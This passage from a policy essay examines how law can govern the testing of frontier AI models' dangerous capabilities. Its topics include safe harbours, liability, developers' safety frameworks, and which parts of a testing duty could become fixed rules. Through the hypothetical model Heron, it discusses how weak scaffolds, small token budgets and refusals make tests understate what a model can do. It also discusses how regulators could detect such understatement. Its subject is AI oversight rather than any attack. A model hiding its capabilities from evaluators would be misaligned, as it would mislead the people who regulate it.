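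Posner partly supports the worry about juries. He writes that judges and jurors are generalists who make many errors on technical questions, and that doctors who fear being sued order unnecessary tests. But he thinks it is unclear whether the cost of this "defensive medicine" exceeds the benefit of greater care. The same uncertainty applies to unnecessary testing of AI models.

Even if the protection it offers is clear, a safe harbour, like a presumption of conformity, is predictable only if a fairly definite rule determines who qualifies. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed the original SB 813 partly because terms such as "heightened care" and "acceptable mitigation of risk" were unclear.

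Another argument for protection is that it persuades companies to join a voluntary scheme. A group of academics and civil society experts supported SB 813 because independent experts could adapt safety requirements faster than government agencies, and developers would have an incentive to comply. If a developer that would otherwise test for 20 days agrees to test for 60 in return for protection, the public may gain. This argument doesn't apply to compulsory tests, since developers must run those anyway. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought that the prospect of winning the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough to persuade developers to join without protection.

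Michigan's experience with drugs suggests that a safe harbour in one state may do little to encourage innovation. From 1996 until 2024, the state protected drug companies from liability for FDA-approved drugs, unless the companies had withheld information from the FDA or bribed its officials. The protection depended mainly on where patients sued, so a company didn't have to do research in Michigan to benefit from it. Michigan patients gave up claims that people elsewhere could still bring, in return for whatever small effect their state had on a national market. A federal safe harbour for AI would affect developers more, but it would also remove claims nationwide.

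### Partial protection

#### Protection that expires

A time limit reduces the damage when a required test goes out of date. Under the original SB 813, each certifying body's designation would have expired after three years, and the attorney general could have revoked it earlier if new technology made the body's methods obsolete. But many tests would be out of date well before three years.

Protection also depends on when the model must be certified. SB 813 would have protected a developer whose model was certified when the injury occurred, so the developer would have kept that protection only by keeping the certificate current for as long as people used the model. If certification at release were enough, a developer could sell the same model for years and remain protected because of one old test.

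A calendar limit would not help Heron's family if the required test was only six months old. The law could instead end the protection for new releases a short time, such as 60 days, after researchers publish a clearly stronger method. Heron's developer would then have lost its protection a month before release. Courts would have to decide what "clearly stronger" means unless a regulator announced each such method. An announcement would also give developers a definite date.

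#### Loss of protection for concealed knowledge

The RISE Act would take protection away from a developer that discovers a new and material failure mode, does not update its published documents within 30 days, and causes harm as a result. A testing law could use the same idea. If Heron's engineers had privately tried the published method and seen a score of 64, the developer could not use the official score of 22 as a defense.

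As with a knowledge requirement for fines, a developer could protect itself by never trying the method. The California Senate Judiciary Committee saw a similar problem in the original SB 813. Companies using a certified model would do better not to examine its dangers, because then nobody could accuse them of causing harm intentionally. The law could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as the revised Clause B does, but this is hard to prove. The law could also presume that a developer knows of any method published in the main research outlets at least 60 days earlier. In the Heron case, this presumption would end the protection whether or not the engineers had tried the method.

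#### Protection only from punitive damages

American juries sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish especially bad conduct. Several states restrict them when a drug or device had FDA approval. New Jersey, for example, generally bars them in such cases unless the manufacturer knowingly withheld or misrepresented information that it had to give the FDA.

Under a similar law for AI, Heron's family could still recover compensation for the death if the developer was negligent, but not punitive damages. The developer would still have a reason to use the published method, because it would have to pay for harm that better testing could have prevented. It would also face less risk of an award far larger than the harm, and that risk is probably what most encourages excessive testing.

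Compensation alone may be too weak an incentive if most victims can't trace an attack to a particular model. If only one victim in four can prove the connection, the developer pays for about a quarter of the harm. Punitive damages are one way to make up the difference. Requiring developers to keep usage records and disclose them in court would let more victims prove their claims. The design would change little in the EU, where courts in most countries do not award punitive damages.

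## Who gives an open standard its content, and when to turn it into rules

A presumption of conformity or a safe harbour is only useful once somebody has written the test that qualifies a developer for it. Until then, somebody has to decide whether Heron's developer should have allowed 10 million tokens per attempt or 50 million.

The developer is the first to decide how much testing an open standard requires, because it can't run a test without choosing a budget. If nobody reviews that choice, it becomes what the law requires in practice. A court could review it, but only years later, for one model, and if somebody brought a case. A standards body could settle the question for every developer, but slowly. A regulator could publish guidance if its staff understood token budgets well enough. An auditor could judge the tests before release, though the developer would probably have chosen and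 paid that auditor.

### Developers who set their own measure

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that companies already give open standards their content in much of AI regulation. Lawmakers required AI systems to be accurate, fair or open to human oversight, and left the details to public bodies that mostly haven't supplied them. Companies therefore decide for themselves what these requirements mean and document how their systems comply. When a case reaches court, that paperwork may be the only detailed account of what compliance involves, so judges are likely to start from it.

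Title VII, the US federal ban on job discrimination, does not explain how an employer should prove that a hiring test is fair. In 1978 federal agencies issued guidelines on comparing pass rates between groups and showing that a test predicts job performance. They wrote these for pencil-and-paper tests and have produced nothing equivalent for AI hiring tools, so the companies that run such tools are filling in the details. The results were worse in the Netherlands, where the tax authority's algorithm for detecting benefit fraud wrongly flagged about 26,000 families. There was no published limit on errors that would have forced officials to stop using it.

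These examples don't involve dangerous capabilities, but the argument applies at least as strongly to elicitation. A statistician with the right data can recalculate a hiring tool's pass rates, but someone who knows only that Heron solved 22 tasks can't calculate how many it would have solved with a technique known only to its developer.

The Code defines the state of the art as the "forefront" of research. If the best elicitation methods exist only inside a few companies, a regulator can't find that forefront by reading papers, and a smaller developer can't reach it. Those companies have little reason to publish their methods, because a better scaffold may be a valuable product feature, and disclosing it gives the regulator grounds to expect more from everyone, including the company that invented it.

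But outsiders supply part of the measure. Most of the team that showed how much a larger token budget helps in hacking tests work at AISI. Any software developer can switch on the memory features that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Companies probably have a bigger advantage in fine-tuning, which requires deep access to the model, and in knowing which tricks suit their own models. A regulator would have to see a company's internal experiments to learn about those methods.

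Just Security proposes a useful test for any AI rule, which is whether it lets a regulator judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. California's SB 53 mostly fails this test for elicitation because it holds developers to frameworks they wrote themselves. The Code does better because a regulator can compare a developer's tests with the products it sells, although the developer still writes the misuse scenarios.

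The article recommends that lawyers and engineers draft provisions together from the start, and that research funders support concepts both groups can use. These steps could prevent some bad drafting, such as a token limit that doesn't specify whether it covers tokens the model reads, but they would not reveal a method that a company keeps secret.

### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

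Leading developers publish safety frameworks explaining how they plan to manage severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a research organisation. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best provision on each criterion from any of the 12 would have scored 54%.

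Five of the criteria concern how companies evaluate capabilities. The medians below are calculated from the published scores.

| What the company should set out | Weight within the group | Highest score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why its elicitation matches what attackers could do | 30% | OpenAI, 90% | 37.5% |
| How often it will repeat its evaluations | 25% | Anthropic, 100% | 5% |
| How it allows for later improvements, such as better scaffolds | 15% | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% | 5% |
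| How outsiders review its testing methods | 15% | G42 and Magic, 25% | 5% |
| How outsiders repeat its evaluations | 15% | Anthropic, 50% | 10% |

On elicitation, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%; G42, Meta and Google DeepMind scored 50%; Amazon scored 25%; and xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored zero. This criterion makes up only 1.5% of the overall score, so a company's total is a poor measure of how well it justifies its elicitation.

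The scores measure written commitments, and a company can test better or worse than it promises. Meta's framework scored 50% for elicitation, but the Future of Life Institute found no description of elicitation in Meta's disclosures about an actual model. OpenAI scored highest but did not specify which techniques it applied in which GPT-5 evaluations. Stelling and colleagues also warn that they scored whether a commitment was present and could not assess the quality of the process behind it.

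They found that companies sometimes weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in hacking evaluations. The final version, from August 2025, left those thresholds out. In February 2026 Anthropic moved away from its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate, though it explained its reasons in detail. These changes concern what follows from a test, but they also matter for testing itself, because a company that can move the threshold after seeing the score has less need to weaken the test to keep a model under it.

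Another weakness is that a framework can let a company judge its safeguards partly by what its competitors are doing, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed. If every developer does this, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its own framework.

### Principles first, then rules

Schuett and colleagues accept that developers will initially decide much of what an open duty means, and want regulators to watch them closely. They propose that lawmakers begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Before releasing a system, developers might have to submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough). Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Regulators would need the power to correct bad practices, and independent organisations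 would run their own evaluations. Governments would meanwhile hire and train staff for this work, and the law would become more specific as good practice emerged.

The proposal would have lawmakers consider each duty separately. They would ask how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what conduct would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far companies' interests differ from the public's. They would then ask who knows enough to write the details and can update them quickly.

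Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices and concluded that model evaluation was one whose requirements should stay abstract. In 2024 they described it as "currently more art than science". A law could name the types of capability to test, involve independent testers and require developers to use the results when deciding on release. But they advised against prescribing a detailed testing regime, even in voluntary technical standards. This is more cautious than the EU's usual method, which combines an open law with a detailed harmonised standard.

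A move from principles to rules is not inevitable. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Schuett and colleagues note an important difference from AI, which is that the early nuclear regulators knew more than industry did because the US military had developed the technology first.

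Their plan depends on seven assumptions, which have held up unevenly since 2024.

| Assumption | Evidence by 2026 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | METR's estimates of one model's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 | Yes |
| Many safety practices are new | AISI and METR have published advice on elicitation, but testers have no agreed way to tell when they have done enough | Partly |
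| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Outside researchers produced important evidence on token budgets | Less clearly than in 2024 |
| Developers' interests differ from the public's | Stelling and colleagues found commitments that companies had weakened without clear justification | Yes |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | AISI has skilled testers and the European Commission can demand access to models, but these are separate bodies | Partly |
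| Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules | No regulator has published a decision on whether a developer's elicitation was adequate | Untested |
| Leading developers can cope with legal uncertainty | The largest can afford it, but smaller companies may face the same duties | For the largest |

Schuett and colleagues think that assessing a safety practice is much easier than specifying one. This assumption is the most important one for elicitation, and it may be wrong. It holds for obvious gaps, such as Heron's 30 refusals. But the government institute had to find a better scaffold and run it with a larger token budget to discover that Heron could solve 64 tasks. A regulator that can't do this may accept the score of 22, and any regulator able to do it already knows enough to write at least some of the requirements.

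If regulators can't judge the tests, the plan leads to the outcome Just Security describes, in which the law appears demanding but developers set their own measure. The proposal therefore depends on close oversight, which is also the part that takes longest to build. A legislature can write a broad principle much faster than a regulator can hire 50 people who know how to elicit a model's hacking abilities.

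The chapter sets no date or trigger for moving to rules. By the time a regulator is ready, companies will have built their testing around their own methods and will have a reason to resist the change. One solution would be to make the regulator publish a yearly list of the techniques it considers ready to require and explain why it left the others out.

### The case for rules that developers do not write

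Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants stronger public control from the start. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in 2026, lists six minimum conditions for a federal law:

- Developers may contribute expertise, but must not set the safety standards alone.
- The standards must be mandatory, and a government authority must have the final say over them.
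- Every frontier model must pass a substantive evaluation before the public can use it, and evaluation must continue afterwards.
- A clear and fair procedure must govern any decision to restrict or stop a model's release.
- Independent reviewers must check that developers comply. Government would do this first, because a private market for such checks doesn't yet exist.
- The federal law may override state laws only narrowly, and complying with it must not protect a developer from liability under state law.

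The main argument is that a company that gains from weak oversight has a conflict of interest and shouldn't write the rules that bind it, however much its engineers know. ARI claims that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this. Stelling and colleagues' findings give this claim some support, but are also consistent with the possibility that a changed commitment may reflect honest learning.

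Another argument for rules is that governments will intervene even without them. In June 2026, according to ARI, Trump administration officials in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked for a delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. ARI describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme. A developer in that position faces the delays of licensing without knowing the requirements for approval, and the public can't tell whether officials acted on evidence or politics. Fixed procedures would help both developers and the public, even if the technical content of the tests stayed open.

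ARI calls its approach "rules-based", but several of its conditions are compatible with standards in Kaplow's sense. A duty to pass a "substantive" evaluation is open-ended, and a government authority could enforce it case by case. Schuett and colleagues also want binding duties and independent checks. They and ARI disagree mainly about who should decide what the standard requires in the early years. Schuett and colleagues would let developers propose methods for regulators to judge, because developers know most. ARI thinks developers have the most to gain from a low standard, so it would give government the authority from the beginning.

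Both concerns are justified, but they apply to different requirements. A government that sets a token budget without knowing the research may choose a bad number. But it can require developers to keep their logs without any secret knowledge, and developers have no special claim to decide whether they should.

### Nursing homes and the reliability of rules

Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, compared the reliability of nursing-home inspections, meaning how consistently inspectors reach the same result. Australian inspectors, who used 31 broad standards, gave more reliable ratings than American inspectors, who worked from hundreds of specific rules. Much of the appeal of binding rules comes from the belief that officials will enforce them more consistently, and this result is evidence against it.

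Braithwaite and Braithwaite call this a reliability paradox, because trying to make one part of the law more reliable can make the law as a whole less reliable. Suppose, to invent an example, that a home breaks one of 500 rules, and each inspector has time to check only 100, chosen at random. Two inspectors who both check that rule will almost certainly agree about it. But if one of them reports the breach, there is only a one-in-five chance that the other checked the rule. With 31 standards, both inspectors can check everything. Even if they disagreed about a failing three times out of ten, the second would confirm the first's finding far more often than under the 500 rules.

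A regulator with a small staff would have the same problem with a 200-page annex on model testing. Its inspectors might check token counts at one company and scaffolds at another, and each developer would learn which pages the inspectors usually skipped. The study therefore supports having few enough fixed requirements that inspectors can check them all.

The comparison has limits even for nursing homes. The two countries differed in more than how they wrote their laws, so differences in training or inspection culture may explain some of the result. Braithwaite and Braithwaite also distinguish reliability from validity, since inspectors can agree with one another and still fail to measure what they are supposed to. Braithwaite and colleagues' *Regulating Aged Care* (2007) later extended the comparison to England and added new evidence from the other two countries.

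Broad standards may work less well for AI testing than for care homes. Care home inspectors visit large numbers of fairly similar homes, where they can watch the staff and talk to residents, and an experienced inspector can recognise bad care on sight. A testing regulator deals with perhaps a dozen companies, and it can't learn from a visit what a model could have done with a better scaffold, because finding that out takes another experiment.

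### Which parts of a testing duty are ready to become rules

Lawmakers can choose a different legal form for each part of a testing duty. The wording in this table is invented.

| Part of the duty | Ready for a fixed rule? | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Yes | Test before release, and every six months while the model is in use |
| Access | Mostly | Give testers a version that does not refuse, and let outside testers write their own reports |
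| Documentation | Yes | Keep every transcript, setting and failed run for five years |
| Minimum compute | For hacking tests, if the regulator can update it | Report results at every token budget in the regulator's annual notice |
| Choice of method | Only a few basics | Supply suitable tools, and compare at least two scaffolds |
| Sufficiency of effort | No | Continue until further work is unlikely to change which safeguards the model needs |

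**Timing** is ready to become a rule because a regulator can check dates easily, and a slightly wrong interval does little harm. Companies have also shown they can commit to a schedule. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months, and Naver every three months or when performance rises sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on this point, so a rule would change what many of them promise. The rule should define "release" to include extensive use inside the company, because a model can cause harm before any customer sees it. A minimum number of testing days is a question of effort rather than timing.

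Requirements for access to models are nearly ready to become rules, because testers need access whatever technique they use. A version of a model that doesn't refuse requests will still be useful when today's scaffolds are obsolete. Schuett and colleagues likewise thought that requirements to give outside researchers and evaluators access could be more specific than most. Independence is just as important, and none of the 12 companies had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Lawmakers could require companies to allow this now. They should leave the security arrangements open, since the safest way to share a dangerous model may depend on the model. Outside testers would also need to keep dangerous details out of anything they publish.

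The case for detailed rules is strongest for **documentation**. Schuett and colleagues reached this conclusion about reporting in 2024. Regulators know roughly what information they need, many developers already publish some of it, and commercial secrecy gives companies a reason to withhold the rest. A developer should have to keep the raw records as well as its own summary. A regulator that sees only the summary has to judge the testing by what the developer chose to mention, which is a version of Just Security's complaint. With transcripts from the raw records, the regulator can count refusals, find broken tools and see whether the model ran out of tokens.

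**Minimum compute** is ready to become a rule only as a floor, and only for some tests. There is good evidence for large token budgets in hacking tests, but extra tokens made almost no difference on a set of medical questions, so one number for every subject would waste money. The regulator should set the floor because it can change a number faster than a legislature or a standards committee can. It could also set the floor in euros, at the price the developer charges its customers, so that as tokens became cheaper, the same sum would buy more of them, as it would for an attacker. The regulator would still have to review the sum, since a developer could raise its prices and a rich attacker could spend more.

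**The choice of method** should mostly stay open, because the best technique differs between models and changes quickly. The exceptions are a few basics that no plausible discovery will make unnecessary, such as a command line in hacking tests. Lawmakers can also require a comparison without prescribing what to compare. A duty to try two substantially different scaffolds would have exposed some of the weakness in Heron's tests, and it wouldn't go out of date as new scaffolds were invented.

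A regulator could move a technique into the fixed part of the duty once outsiders have reproduced its benefits on models from several developers and inspectors can confirm its use from the logs. It should also consider what would happen if the technique stopped working. An early rule carries little risk if developers would only waste a little computing power, but the regulator should wait for stronger evidence if the technique takes months or involves dangerous material.

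**Sufficiency of effort** is the least ready to become a rule, because nobody has a dependable sign that a tester has found everything a model can do. The most obvious rule, letting developers stop when scores level off, would be unreliable because a poor scaffold can also make scores level off. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose only slightly between the two highest effort settings in the Standard harness. A tester who saw only those results might have concluded that the model was near its limit, although better memory raised its score much further. The right amount of effort also depends on who might attack and how much damage they could do, and the developer shouldn't judge that alone. Before testing, a developer can write down what result would persuade it to stop. The regulator can then check whether that result justifies stopping by giving the model to testers who don't work for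 the company.
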